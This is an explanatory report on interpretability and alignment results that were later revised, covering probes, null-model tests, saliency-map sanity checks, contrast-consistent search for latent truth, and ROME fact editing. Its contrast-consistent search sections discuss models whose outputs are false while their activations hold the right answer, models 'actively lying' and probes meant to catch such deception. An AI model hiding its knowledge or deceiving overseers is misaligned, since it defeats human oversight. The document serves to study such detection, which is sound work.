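# Alignment and interpretability results that were celebrated and later revised

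## What it means for a result to be revised

AI alignment researchers try to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend, including in situations nobody has tested. Interpretability researchers study what a neural network has learned and why it behaves as it does, whereas ordinary tests only examine its outputs. The two fields overlap because a network could pass its tests for bad reasons, and looking inside it might reveal this. Both fields are young, and several results that researchers welcomed as real progress later seemed to show less than they had at first. At least one idea that many had given up has come back. A revision here means a later change, downward or upward, in what people take a result to show.

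*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) lists among the field's goals monitoring AI systems for signs of dangerous reasoning, changing their internal mechanisms, and predicting how they will act in new situations. It defines understanding how a network makes decisions as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour or reach some other practical goal. A plausible story about a network is not enough to meet this demanding standard.

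### Inside a language model

A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic. Its *weights* are the numbers that training has fixed. Its *activations* are the numbers it computes while processing one particular input, so they change with every input. The computation runs through a series of *layers*. A language model first turns each word or piece of a word into a list of numbers, a vector, and each layer then computes something from that vector and adds the result back in. Researchers call the running vector the *residual stream*. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the work of one layer, leaving out some rescaling, as

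$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \text{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Here $h_{\ell-1}$ is the stream as it enters layer $\ell$. The attention part, Attn, moves information between positions in the text. The feed-forward part, MLP, then works on each position separately, starting from $h'_\ell$, the stream after attention's output has been added. Since every layer only adds to the stream, the stream at any depth equals the original word vector plus the outputs of all the layers so far.

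An *MLP neuron* is one hidden unit of the feed-forward part. It takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the stream and applies a simple nonlinear function, classically one that turns negative values into zero. Popular accounts use "neuron" more loosely, for any single number in the network's internal state.

A *linear probe* is a simple classifier that researchers train on activations to detect some property of the input. Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten has a toy version with three neurons. The average activations on material about cats are (0.8, 0, 0.35), which defines a "cat direction". Suppose a new text produces the activations (0.9, 0.1, 0.4). Multiplying the matching entries and adding the products gives 0.8 × 0.9 + 0 × 0.1 + 0.35 × 0.4 = 0.86. A text about tax law that produces (0.1, 0.9, 0.2) scores 0.15. With a cut-off at 0.5, only the first text is classified as being about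 cats. A real probe does the same with thousands of numbers, using multipliers fitted to give the smallest error on labelled examples.

A good score means that the property can be read from the activations, but the network may not use it, since later layers may ignore it. One test is to delete the cat direction and run the rest of the network. Removing the cat component from (0.9, 0.1, 0.4) leaves roughly (0.00, 0.10, 0.01). If the network then stops writing about cats, it was probably relying on that direction, unless the deletion also damaged something else. If nothing changes, the test is inconclusive because, as Barez and colleagues point out, the network may store the same information in a second place.

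The *superposition hypothesis* is the idea that networks store more concepts than they have neurons by letting the concepts overlap. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage et al., 2022) gave it its modern form. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li et al., 2026) works through the smallest case, two concepts stored in a single number. The network adds 1 when the first concept is present and subtracts 1 when the second is, so a positive value means the first and a negative value means the second. The scheme fails only when both are present and cancel, which happens in one text out of ten thousand if each appears independently in one out of a hundred. Because the number now stands for two concepts, superposition would therefore explain *polysemantic* neurons, which respond to several apparently unrelated things. It is still a hypothesis, and the evidence for it bears mostly on the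 later dispute over whether anyone can understand single neurons.

### Measurement, interpretation, consequence

Suppose a team trains a linear probe on a chatbot's activations to detect whether the user is a child. The probe is right 94% of the time on messages not used to train it, half of them from children. The team announces that the chatbot represents its users' ages and that developers can now protect children better.

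That announcement contains three claims. The *measurement* is that this classifier scored 94% on these messages. The *interpretation* is that the chatbot represents age. The *consequence* is that developers can rely on the probe for safety. Either of the last two can be false even if the claim before it is true, so each claim needs its own evidence.

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of refusal, when a model declines to do what a user asks, to show how far an interpretation can go beyond what was measured. If the activations at some layer predict refusal, a researcher can say that refusal is decodable there, but not yet that the layer computes it. Changing the activations and seeing the refusal rate change is stronger evidence. It supports the claim that this intervention works under the tested conditions. But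 it does not show that the researcher has found *the* mechanism of refusal, or that the effect will survive a new jailbreak (a trick that gets a model to comply anyway).

In a pilot study, the same group examined 186 claims in 50 papers and found that roughly half could be read more strongly than the evidence supported. This does not mean that half of interpretability is wrong.

They graded the papers' verbs, such as "encodes" and "mediates", which some authors may use out of habit. They attributed the gap to a young field's unsettled vocabulary, not to unreliable findings. The figure measures how often a reader could overestimate what a paper showed.

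Shi and colleagues distinguish more finely between claims about a feature, their word for a property that a network represents. They describe six levels. The lowest-level claim is that the activations carry some information about the feature. A claim near the middle is that the network still behaves the same when a researcher replaces the activations with a reconstruction. The highest-level claim is that the researcher's account correctly predicts what the network will do under changes that weren't used to build the account. A method can do well at one level and fail at the next. For example, a reconstruction may preserve the behaviour without reproducing the computation that originally produced it.

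Claims about a result's consequences get less scrutiny. *Rigor in AI* (2025) complains that AI researchers often treat what their results mean, and what people should do next, as self-evident. Interpretability researchers usually assume, without saying so, that understanding a model makes it safer. Barez and colleagues call that assumption largely untested, and for each safety task they ask whether people could do it just as well without looking inside the model.

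### Five kinds of revision

The imaginary age probe can meet five different fates. In all of them the original 94% remains a correct count.

Suppose first that every child's message in the data came from one homework site whose software removes capital letters. When a second team restores the capitals, the probe's accuracy falls to 50%, no better than guessing. The probe had learned to detect missing capitals. Its result was an *artifact*, meaning that the method would have produced it whether or not the chatbot represented age. The interpretation is no longer supported, and neither is the consequence drawn from it. One safeguard is to test a method on a null model, a random or irrelevant system in which a sound method should find nothing.

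*Narrowing* is milder. The data are sound this time, but the probe reaches 94% only on English messages about school, and gets 61% on Spanish messages. Something about age can be read from the activations, but in fewer cases than the team had claimed. This can matter a great deal for safety, because a deployed system will receive out-of-distribution inputs, which differ systematically from the training data.

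A probe can also hold up everywhere it is tested and still stop being useful. Suppose a student counts words in the raw messages, never opens the chatbot, and also gets 94%. Word counting is the *baseline* here, a simpler method that a new one must beat to count as useful, and it has matched the probe. The chatbot may well represent age, but there is no longer a practical reason to look for it there. *Towards understanding the de-adoption of low-value clinical practices*, a review of how doctors abandon treatments, separates replacement, in which a more effective practice supplants the current one, from reversal, in which the current practice turns out to be ineffective or harmful. An artifact resembles a reversal, while a matched baseline is closer to replacement, except that the baseline only has to equal the probe and is often the older method and easier to run.

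A team sometimes *drops work as a research priority* even though nobody has found anything wrong with it. Suppose the company behind a chatbot starts checking ages at sign-up, and the head of a team studying age probes writes that they no longer justify the staff time. The evidence for the team's claims is as good as it was before.

The last possibility is that the unfavourable verdict itself turns out to be wrong. Suppose researchers gave up on the probe because it scored 61% on Spanish messages, and three years later someone discovers that more than a third of those messages were mislabelled. With the right labels, the score is 91%. The result is now *restored after being dropped*, though in a somewhat different form, since it covers two languages at slightly different levels of accuracy.

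Real cases combine these kinds of revision. One paper may contain a measurement that holds up, an interpretation that later work narrows, and a promised safety benefit that disappears in comparison with a baseline, so each claim has to be judged separately.

### Which cases count

A result qualifies if written records show that it was celebrated at the time and later reassessed. Evidence of celebration can be a laboratory's announcement, a strong claim in the paper itself, or other researchers building on the result as settled. The reassessment must be a reasoned judgement, by critics or the original authors, that the result shows less or more than people had thought. A description of the field's general mood, even if fair, does not by itself qualify any particular result. One such description is Astral Codex Ten's account of interpretability researchers as being in high spirits after a breakthrough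 in 2023, confused and miserable by 2024–2025, and now excited again.

The cases in this report were chosen because they were revised, so they cannot be used to estimate how often results get revised. That would require following all celebrated results forward, including those that held up. John Ioannidis did this for medicine in *Contradicted and initially stronger effects in highly cited clinical research* (2005), using studies with more than 1,000 citations each. Of the 45 that had reported an effective treatment, later research contradicted 7, found weaker effects for another 7, and replicated 20. The other 11 remained largely unchallenged.

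### What survives a revision

A revised result can still be useful. The measurement usually still holds, and some applications need little more than that. For example, a filter that flags messages from children must be able to detect from a chatbot's activations that the writer is a child, on the kind of messages it will process, but the chatbot itself need not use that information. Refuting a more ambitious interpretation may therefore leave the application unaffected. Sharkey and colleagues go further and allow that even confused concepts can be useful in practice while the foundations are still missing.

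Dropped research priorities are easy to mistake for refutations. In 1977, the philosopher Larry Laudan distinguished between accepting a theory, which means treating it as if it were true, and pursuing it, which means choosing to work on it. The two choices have different criteria. Laudan thought it rational to pursue a research tradition that is solving problems faster than its rivals, even if a rival has solved more of them so far. Fischer (2025), in *The Pursuitworthiness of Experiments*, extends the distinction to experiments, where the choice to pursue one depends on how much there is to learn, how likely the work is to succeed, and what it will cost.

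A laboratory may stop working on age probes because the probes do not work, but it may also stop because they work and there is little left to learn, or because another project looks like a better use of the same people. Similarly, continued funding shows that somebody expects more from a line of work, but not whether its past claims are true. The decision to stop or continue is some evidence about the method, since the people who made it usually know the method well. How much evidence it provides depends on the experiments they give as their reasons.

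## Explanations that fit any model: saliency maps and the search for a truth direction

In a famous example of an artifact from neuroscience, Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner in 2009, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and analysed the scan with methods that were standard at the time. The results showed spots in the fish's brain that seemed to predict the emotional situations. These were false alarms caused by the number of statistical tests. A scan divides the brain into many small cubes, and the software tests each one separately. If each test has a one-in-twenty chance of a false alarm, a thousand tests on a dead brain will give about fifty false alarms, unless the researcher sets a stricter threshold to allow for the number of tests.

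Méloux and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, argue that research on neural networks has the same problem. They call a result a dead salmon if a complete analysis of a system known to lack the relevant mechanism still produces an explanation. An explanation is evidence about a network only if the same procedure would have given a different result for a network that works differently. Researchers check this with a null model, usually a network with the same architecture but random weights, which has learned nothing. Shuffling the labels or randomising a single block of layers gives null models that rule out other alternatives.

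The test itself is simple. Pick a score for the explanation, such as a probe's accuracy, and compute it for the trained network and for $B$ random ones. Then

$$\hat p = \frac{1 + (\text{number of random networks that score at least as well})}{B+1}$$

If 7 of 100 random networks match the trained one, $\hat p$ is 8/101, or about 0.08, which is above the conventional threshold of 0.05. Getting below that threshold takes at least 20 random networks, because the smallest possible $\hat p$ with 20 is 1/21, or about 0.048.

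Méloux and colleagues trained linear probes on the activations of BERT, an early language model from Google, to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. The probes beat random guessing by a wide margin at every layer, but they didn't do significantly better at any layer than probes on 100 randomised copies of BERT. For parts of speech (noun, verb and so on), only probes on the middle layers beat those on the random copies. The other layers may still contain the information, since much of it is already present in the words and survives being passed through random layers. A probe can therefore beat guessing by using information that was in the network's input, rather than anything the network learned.

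A third experiment, which had a more favourable result, repeated a well-known test in which a probe reads the latitude and longitude of places from a model's activations on their names. In the small language model Pythia-160m, a probe using only the word vectors explained about 45% of the variation in location. Adding random layers reduced this to about 38%. The trained layers did somewhat better than the random ones, and by the end of the network the difference was far too large to be chance. The model learns some geography beyond its word vectors, but less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

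### When several explanations fit

Beating a random network is a low bar, as Méloux and colleagues admit. Their larger proposal is to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate, with stated assumptions and a margin of error. A researcher would first declare which questions the explanation should answer, which explanations are allowed, and how to measure mistakes. The error of an explanation $e$ is then

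$$L_\mu(e) = \mathbb{E}_{q \sim \mu}\big[D(q(\mathfrak{C}), S_e(q))\big]$$

$q$ is a question about the network, such as what it would output if a certain activation were set to 1. The true answer is $q(\mathfrak{C})$, the answer given by the explanation is $S_e(q)$, and $D$ measures the gap between them. The average is over the declared questions, weighted by $\mu$. If exactly one allowed explanation has the lowest error, the problem is *identifiable*. Otherwise, the evidence doesn't distinguish between the explanations tied for the lowest error, and the researcher should report all of them.

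The smallest example is a network whose input is 0 or 1. Two internal nodes, A and B, each copy the input, and the output is 1 if either node is 1. An account in which only A determines the output predicts every output correctly, and so does an account in which only B does. The two accounts are equally simple, so preferring the simpler one doesn't help. Forcing A to 1 while the input is 0 rules out the B-only account, because the network outputs 1 and that account predicts 0. In a large network, nobody knows in advance which interventions would distinguish the candidate explanations.

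This position paper presents its framework as tentative and exempts exploratory work from it. But each of the two faults it describes had already undermined a popular method: an explanation can persist after the network is destroyed, or it can be one of many equally good explanations.

### Saliency maps

An image classifier turns the brightness values of an image's pixels into a score for each possible label, such as "bird". A *saliency map* is a second image that highlights the pixels that mattered for the score. The basic version uses the gradient, which is how fast the score changes when one pixel gets slightly brighter:

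$$E_{\text{grad}}(x) = \frac{\partial S}{\partial x}$$

For a classifier that takes two pixels and computes the score $3x_1 - x_2$, the gradient is (3, −1). Brightening the first pixel raises the score, and brightening the second lowers it a third as fast. If new weights changed the score to $-2x_1 + 5x_2$, the gradient, and so the saliency map, would change to (−2, 5), as it should. In a deep network, backpropagation computes the gradient by working back from the score to the pixels one layer at a time, multiplying the slopes along the way.

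Raw gradient maps look noisy, so researchers proposed many refinements, which they often judged by how convincing the pictures looked. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether the maps depended on the classifier at all. They first replaced the learned weights with random ones, starting at the layer nearest the output and moving down until all the weights were random, and compared the maps at each stage with the original. One of the networks was Inception v3, a widely used classifier trained on the ImageNet photograph collection. The results divided the methods into three groups.

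| Method | How it makes the map | Effect of random weights |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Slope of the score for each pixel | Map changes |
| GradCAM | Slopes at the last convolutional layer, giving a coarse map | Map changes |
| Guided Backpropagation | Gradient, with negative slopes set to zero on the way back | Almost no change |
| Guided GradCAM | GradCAM multiplied by Guided Backpropagation | Almost no change |
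| Gradient × input | Each slope multiplied by the pixel's own value | Looks similar, but signs are scrambled |
| Integrated gradients | Slopes averaged between a blank image and the real one, times the difference between the images | Looks similar, but signs are scrambled |

The second test randomised the training labels instead of the weights. The group trained networks on these labels until they had memorised more than 95% of the training set. Such a network does no better than guessing on new images, so its maps should look different from those of a network trained on the correct labels. Gradient and GradCAM maps did change. Guided Backpropagation maps changed somewhat but still marked most of a handwritten digit as evidence for the answer, and a person looking only at the map could have accepted it as an explanation.

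Adebayo and colleagues compared these maps with the output of a classical edge detector, which marks sharp transitions in an image and uses neither a classifier nor training data. Its pictures closely resembled those of Guided Backpropagation. Pictures from methods that multiply by the input survive for an even simpler reason. An image's outline is still visible after the image is multiplied by random numbers. Viewers saw a bird outlined in the map and concluded that the network had relied on the bird.

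### What the defenders replied

The first reply came before the full paper and addressed a workshop version, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018), which had reported that random and trained networks produced similar explanations. In a note on that version, Sundararajan and Taly (2018) traced the result for integrated gradients to two choices in the analysis. The workshop paper had ignored the signs of the pixel values, which show whether each pixel counted for or against the label. It had also included the black pixels, which make up nearly 80% of a typical digit image and get a value of exactly zero under any network because they match the blank image. These shared zeros raise the correlation between two maps even if the rest is random. With the signs kept, the correlation fell to zero. The full paper reported results both with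 and without signs, so integrated gradients appears there as a mixed case rather than a failure. Sundararajan and Taly added that they had not shown the maps to be trustworthy, only that this evidence did not show them to be untrustworthy.

Guided Backpropagation also had defenders. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) pointed out that a digit image contains only the digit, so a trained and a random network might both highlight it without any fault in the method. They built tasks in which the correct map for a trained network had to differ from the one for a random network. In one task, each image joined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided Backpropagation passed this test because it highlighted only the espresso for the trained network but both photographs for a random one.

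Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, criticised the scoring. A map of pure noise changes completely every time, so it gets an excellent score although it explains nothing. They also showed that randomising only the upper layers leaves much of the network's behaviour in place. If the lower layers don't respond to a patch of grass, the upper layers can't either, so a faithful map should leave the grass dark both before and after randomisation. When they covered parts of images and measured the effect on the classifier's output, Guided Backpropagation predicted the effect better than the plain gradient did.

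These replies narrow the 2018 finding but do not overturn it. The claim that Guided Backpropagation is independent of the model is too strong, since its maps of the espresso images clearly depend on the model. But the point about lower layers has less force at the end of the original test, when every layer was random. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, the kind people used the method for, the map barely changed even when the whole network was randomized, so a user could not have learned much from it about what the network had learned. Passing the test, however, shows only that a map depends on the network somehow, and Binder and colleagues are right that this is no basis for ranking methods.

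Yona and Greenfeld did not dispute the principle that a method for explaining a model should depend on the model. Testing for this has become routine. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), which introduces an image classifier with built-in explanations, runs the 2018 check on its own maps, and other researchers have extended random baselines to sparse autoencoders.

### Contrast-consistent search

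A language model can produce false statements even when it has the information to do better, because it imitates human mistakes or because training rewarded answers that merely looked right. If researchers could read off what the model treats as true, they could compare that with its output. But an ordinary linear probe needs labelled examples, which don't exist for questions that no human can answer. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) proposed a method that needs no labels, called *contrast-consistent search* (CCS).

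The method starts with pairs of opposite statements, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". The researcher feeds both to the model and records the activations. Since the obvious difference between them is the last word, the researcher subtracts the average "Yes" activations from every "Yes" statement and the average "No" activations from every "No" statement. A linear probe then turns each statement's activations into a number between 0 and 1, which is supposed to be the probability that the statement is true. With $p^+$ for the "Yes" statement and $p^-$ for the "No" statement, training minimises the average of

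$$\underbrace{\big[p^+ - (1 - p^-)\big]^2}_{\text{consistency}} + \underbrace{\min\{p^+, p^-\}^2}_{\text{confidence}}$$

The first term, consistency, is small when the two probabilities add up to one. The second, confidence, stops the probe from outputting 0.5 for everything. Suppose the probe gives 0.9 to "Yes" and 0.2 to "No". The consistency term is (0.9 − 0.8)² = 0.01 and the confidence term is 0.2² = 0.04, for a loss of 0.05. Two outputs of 0.5 would give a loss of 0.25, and two outputs of 0.9, which contradict each other, would give 1.45.

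A probe that gave 0.2 to "Yes" and 0.9 to "No" would also have a loss of 0.05, although it gives the higher probability to the false claim that cats are not mammals. The loss does not depend on which answer is true. Burns and colleagues tried both labellings in their evaluation and kept the one with the higher accuracy, so no probe could score below 50%.

Across ten datasets and five language models, CCS answered 71.2% of questions correctly. Asking the models directly, with their answers adjusted to be half yes and half no, gave 67.2%, and a probe trained with labels gave 83.7%. These averages exclude a sixth model, which had trained on most of the datasets. CCS scored almost 13 points higher than direct questioning for T5, but two points lower for RoBERTa. A probe trained on one dataset often worked on others, even when the answer words differed, and the group took this as a sign that the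 models have a general representation of truth.

In their most striking experiment, Burns and colleagues put wrongly answered questions before the real one. The accuracy of the model UnifiedQA fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, but CCS on the same model stayed high, at 83.8%. The probe seemed able to recover correct answers from a model's activations even while its outputs were wrong. Burns and colleagues described the work as a proof of concept that researchers may not need an external source of truth, but listed among its limits that they had not tested the method on a model that was actively lying. Huben (2022), in *My reservations about discovering latent knowledge*, soon objected that the misleading questions had significantly reduced the accuracy of only one of the six models, so the experiment had hardly tested robustness. A footnote in the original paper also reports that correctly answered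 questions had much the same effect, so the unusual input may simply have thrown the model off.

### Any feature will do

The case for CCS rested on the claim that few things inside a language model besides truth have this consistent structure. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved that a probe for any yes-or-no property $h$ of a question can reach zero loss by outputting $p^+ = h$ and $p^- = 1 - h$. Suppose $h$ is whether the question contains an even number of letters. If the number is even, the probe gives 1 to "Yes" and 0 to "No". These add up to one, so the consistency term is zero, and the smaller of them is 0, so the confidence term is zero too. If the number is odd, the outputs swap and the loss is again zero. This probe therefore does as well on the CCS loss as any truth probe could.

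A second theorem covers less extreme probabilities. Flipping any probe's answers on any set of questions, so that each probability $p$ becomes $1 - p$, leaves the loss unchanged. This holds for a version of the loss that the group had corrected to treat high and low probabilities alike. Every way of sorting the questions can therefore achieve the same loss, so the problem is not identifiable in the sense that Méloux and colleagues later gave the word.

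The theorems show that such probes exist, but not that a linear probe on real activations can express them or that training will find them, so CCS might still find truth in practice. Farquhar and colleagues tested this on three language models, with the clearest results on Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from DeepMind. For each model, they compared CCS with clustering and with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which the data vary most. Neither of these standard methods uses consistency.

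In the first experiment, the word "Banana" or "Shed" was added at random to the end of film reviews. The task was to tell whether a review was positive. All the methods had done well on unaltered reviews, but with the added words their accuracy fell to 50%, the level of chance. PCA and clustering sorted the reviews by the added word instead. So did many of the CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting values, and some did so with 100% accuracy.

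No real dataset is likely to contain such a feature, so the next experiment used a more realistic one. The prompt now introduced Alice, an expert whom everybody copies, and said that she thought the review was positive or negative, again at random. All the methods predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. In a third version, Alice gave no opinion on the text in question, but earlier examples showed her answering wrongly whenever the text was about a company, because she dislikes capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes then gave her wrong answer on company texts, while doing well on other topics. The other methods mostly gave the right answer.

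The paper cautions that when Alice's opinion is explicit, the probes may not have found the model's representation of her beliefs, because a probe could get the same result by checking whether the word "positive" or "negative" appears twice in the prompt.

Two further results don't depend on planted features. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, adding an instruction to read the questions literally led to considerably different accuracy for the methods on Chinchilla, which should not happen if they detect what the model knows. The predictions of CCS and PCA also agreed with each other more than their accuracies alone would explain. Burns and colleagues had found that a PCA version reached 70.1%, against 71.2% for CCS, and took this as evidence that truth is prominent in the activations. Farquhar and colleagues took it as evidence that the consistency loss does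 little and that both methods pick up whatever is most prominent, and only this reading also explains the results with planted bananas.

### What is left of the truth direction

The original accuracy figures stand, and Farquhar and colleagues thought that comparing activations on opposite statements could still be a useful tool. An ordinary probe trained with labels worked well in all their experiments, so the information was present in the activations but the unlabelled search had failed to find it. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, a 2024 follow-up, traces the problem to the subtraction of averages. This step removes the most prominent difference between the statements, the answer word, but the next most prominent difference may not be knowledge.

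*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) reported more encouraging results from models deliberately trained to make mistakes. Probes trained on examples where such a model answered truthfully also worked on examples where it did not, and probes trained on easy questions also worked on harder ones. These results support part of the original hope, that a model's activations can hold the right answer while its output is wrong. They give less support to the idea that a search without labels can identify the right answer.

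This problem was still unsolved in 2026. In *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested CCS, PCA, several prompting methods and probes trained on easy labelled questions, using Meta's Llama 3.1 models. Most methods still found the most prominent feature. On a set of political claims, they tended to sort by political leaning, although the prompt clearly stated a different task. The group wanted the methods to be uncertain about political value judgements, but when these were mixed with mathematics problems, many methods were as confident about the politics as about the mathematics. One prompting method classed every politically liberal answer as correct. Combining many probes sometimes helped, as did adding a few easy labels to the CCS loss, but no method did reliably well on all the tests.

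Labels have limits too. They record what people believe, which may differ from what the model has learned, and nobody can write them for a system that knows more than its supervisors. Methods that need no labels would be most valuable in those cases, for example to detect an AI breaking the law in ways that humans would miss. But Canavan and colleagues point out that nobody would have the right answers to check the probe against, so it could keep measuring the wrong thing unnoticed until it failed badly.

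## Where a fact is stored: causal tracing and ROME

A language model that completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle" must have stored that fact in its weights in some form. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) concluded that the feed-forward (MLP) parts of the middle layers store such facts, and supported this by editing individual facts there. A year later, another group found that editing these layers works just as well for facts that seem to be stored in quite different layers.

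Much of the disagreement comes from the phrase "stored here", which can mean three things. It can mean that restoring a damaged internal state at this location brings back the right answer, that changing the weights at this location changes the answer, or, in the strongest sense, that the knowledge is here and nowhere else.

In the small network from the discussion of identifiability, nodes A and B both copy the input, and the output is 1 if either node is 1. Suppose the input should be 1, but damage turns it into 0, so the output is also 0. Setting either A or B back to 1 restores the output, so neither node is the only place where the information is stored. An engineer could also make the output permanently 0 by changing the output node's rule, so an edit can work without changing either stored copy.

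A developer can correct an outdated fact by editing some weights that change the answer, but removing dangerous knowledge for good requires dealing with every place where it is stored.

### Tracing one fact

*Causal tracing* compares three runs of a model on the same prompt, such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". In the *clean run*, the model processes the prompt normally, and the researcher records the residual stream at every layer and token (a word or piece of a word). In the *corrupted run*, the researcher adds random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle" before the first layer. The noise is three times as large as the normal spread of such vectors, so the model loses much of the information about the subject and will probably answer incorrectly. The *restored run* starts with the same noise, but the researcher replaces the residual stream at one layer and one token with its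 value from the clean run, then lets the model compute the rest normally.

The *indirect effect* of a state is the amount of probability that this brings back to the right answer:

$$\text{IE} = P_{*,\,\text{clean } h_i^{(\ell)}}[o] - P_*[o]$$

Here $o$ is the right answer, $h_i^{(\ell)}$ is the state at token $i$ and layer $\ell$, and the star marks runs with noise. Suppose "Seattle" has a probability of 0.90 in the clean run and 0.10 in the corrupted run, so the noise has a total effect of 0.80. If restoring one state raises the probability to 0.34, that state has an indirect effect of 0.24. Repeating this for every layer and token shows which states matter.

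Meng and colleagues averaged such maps over 1,000 factual statements for GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model with 1.5 billion parameters. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single state at the subject's last token, such as the "le" in "Needle", recovered up to 8.7 points, peaking at layer 15. Restoring states at the end of the prompt also had large effects in the last layers, as expected, because the model is about to produce its answer there. The earlier site, in the middle layers, was a new finding.

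The residual stream at layer 15 includes the output of every earlier layer, so a large effect there does not by itself show that layer 15 supplies the fact. The group therefore restored the MLP and attention outputs separately. At the last subject token, restoring MLP outputs raised the probability of the correct answer by up to 6.6 percentage points, while restoring attention outputs raised it by only 1.6.

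They also froze the MLPs at that token in their corrupted state and restored the residual stream again. Restoring the lowest layers no longer helped, so their effect must have depended on the MLPs above them. Restoring higher layers still helped, presumably because the MLPs that mattered had already contributed to those states. Freezing attention did not produce this pattern.

Meng and colleagues proposed that the middle MLPs add learned information about a subject to the stream at the end of the subject's name, and that attention in higher layers then copies it to the end of the prompt. This explanation locates a fact only to a region of the network, and they even conjectured that any one of the middle MLP layers could store a given fact equally well. Tracing also doesn't rule out further copies of the fact elsewhere, as with nodes A and B.

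### Deriving the edit

The group tested their explanation by trying to write a new fact into a single MLP layer. Their method, *Rank-One Model Editing* (ROME), changes only the second of the layer's two weight matrices, $W$. It treats $W$ as an associative memory that stores pairs of vectors, each made up of a *key* and a *value*. The key $k$ represents a subject, and multiplying it by $W$ retrieves the value $v = Wk$, which contains information about that subject. The key is the vector of the layer's neuron activations, and the value is what the layer adds to the residual stream.

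Put the existing keys into the columns of a matrix $K$ and their values into the columns of $V$. If $W$ is the best fit to these pairs in the least-squares sense, then $WKK^\top = VK^\top$. The edit should make a new key $k_*$ retrieve a new value $v_*$ and disturb the old pairs as little as possible:

$$\text{minimise } \lVert \hat W K - V \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \hat W k_* = v_*$$

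Lagrange multipliers, the standard tool for minimising under a constraint, give the condition $(\hat W K - V)K^\top = \Lambda k_*^\top$ for some vector $\Lambda$. Subtracting the equation for $W$ and writing $C$ for $KK^\top$ leaves $(\hat W - W)C = \Lambda k_*^\top$. Solving for $\hat W$, and then using the constraint to find $\Lambda$, gives

$$\hat W = W + \Lambda (C^{-1}k_*)^\top, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}$$

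The change is one column multiplied by one row, so it has rank one. $C$ measures how heavily the old keys use each direction, and its inverse weights the change toward the directions they use less.

A toy memory with two-number keys and values shows the effect. Let the value (1, 0) mean Seattle and (0, 1) mean Paris. The memory holds ten keys. One of them, (1, 0), belongs to another Seattle landmark and retrieves Seattle. The other nine are all (0, 1) and retrieve (0, 0), which means neither city. The matrices are then

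$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad C = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 9 \end{pmatrix}$$

The Space Needle's key is (1, 1), which retrieves (1, 0), or Seattle. Moving it to Paris means changing the value by (−1, 1). $C^{-1}k_*$ is (1, 1/9), and its product with $k_*$ is 10/9. Dividing one by the other gives the row (0.9, 0.1), so

$$\hat W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} -1 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 0.9 & 0.1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.1 & -0.1 \\ 0.9 & 0.1 \end{pmatrix}$$

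The Space Needle's key now retrieves exactly (0, 1), or Paris. The nine common keys retrieve (−0.1, 0.1), which is close to what they retrieved before. If the edit had ignored $C$ and split the change evenly between the two directions, they would have retrieved (−0.5, 0.5). The other Seattle landmark's key now retrieves (0.1, 0.9), which is also close to Paris. A real layer has thousands of dimensions to separate subjects, but editing one subject can still change what the layer retrieves for similar ones.

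In a real model, ROME obtains $k_*$ by averaging the neurons' activations at the subject's last token across 50 short random lead-ins. It finds $v_*$ by adjusting the layer's output at that token until the whole model predicts "Paris", with a penalty for changing how the model completes "Space Needle is a". A successful edit therefore doesn't prove that the old answer came from this layer, because the search accepts any output that makes the later layers produce the new answer.

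### How well ROME worked

Existing tests of model editing were too easy because the new answers were often ones to which the model already assigned a high probability. Meng and colleagues built a harder test, *CounterFact*, with 21,919 records of false statements such as "Pierre Curie's area of work is medicine". An edit succeeds if the false answer becomes more probable than the true one, on the original prompt and on paraphrases, while similar subjects keep their true answers. The table shows the success rate (%) for GPT-2 XL on 7,500 records. The last column is the harmonic mean of the others, which is low if any of them is low.

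| Method | Original prompt | Paraphrases | Similar subjects | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 | 30.5 |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 | 65.1 |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on weight changes | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 | 66.9 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 | 89.2 |

Ordinary fine-tuning changed the fact but damaged neighbouring facts. Limiting the weight changes protected those facts, but the new fact then carried over less well to paraphrases. ROME did well on both. After the Curie edit, the model credited him with the first vaccine but still described another physicist, Robert Millikan, as an astronomer, as it had before the edit. When fifteen volunteers compared generated texts, they were 1.8 times as likely to rate ROME's text as more consistent with the new fact than the text from limited fine-tuning, but they found ROME's text somewhat less fluent.

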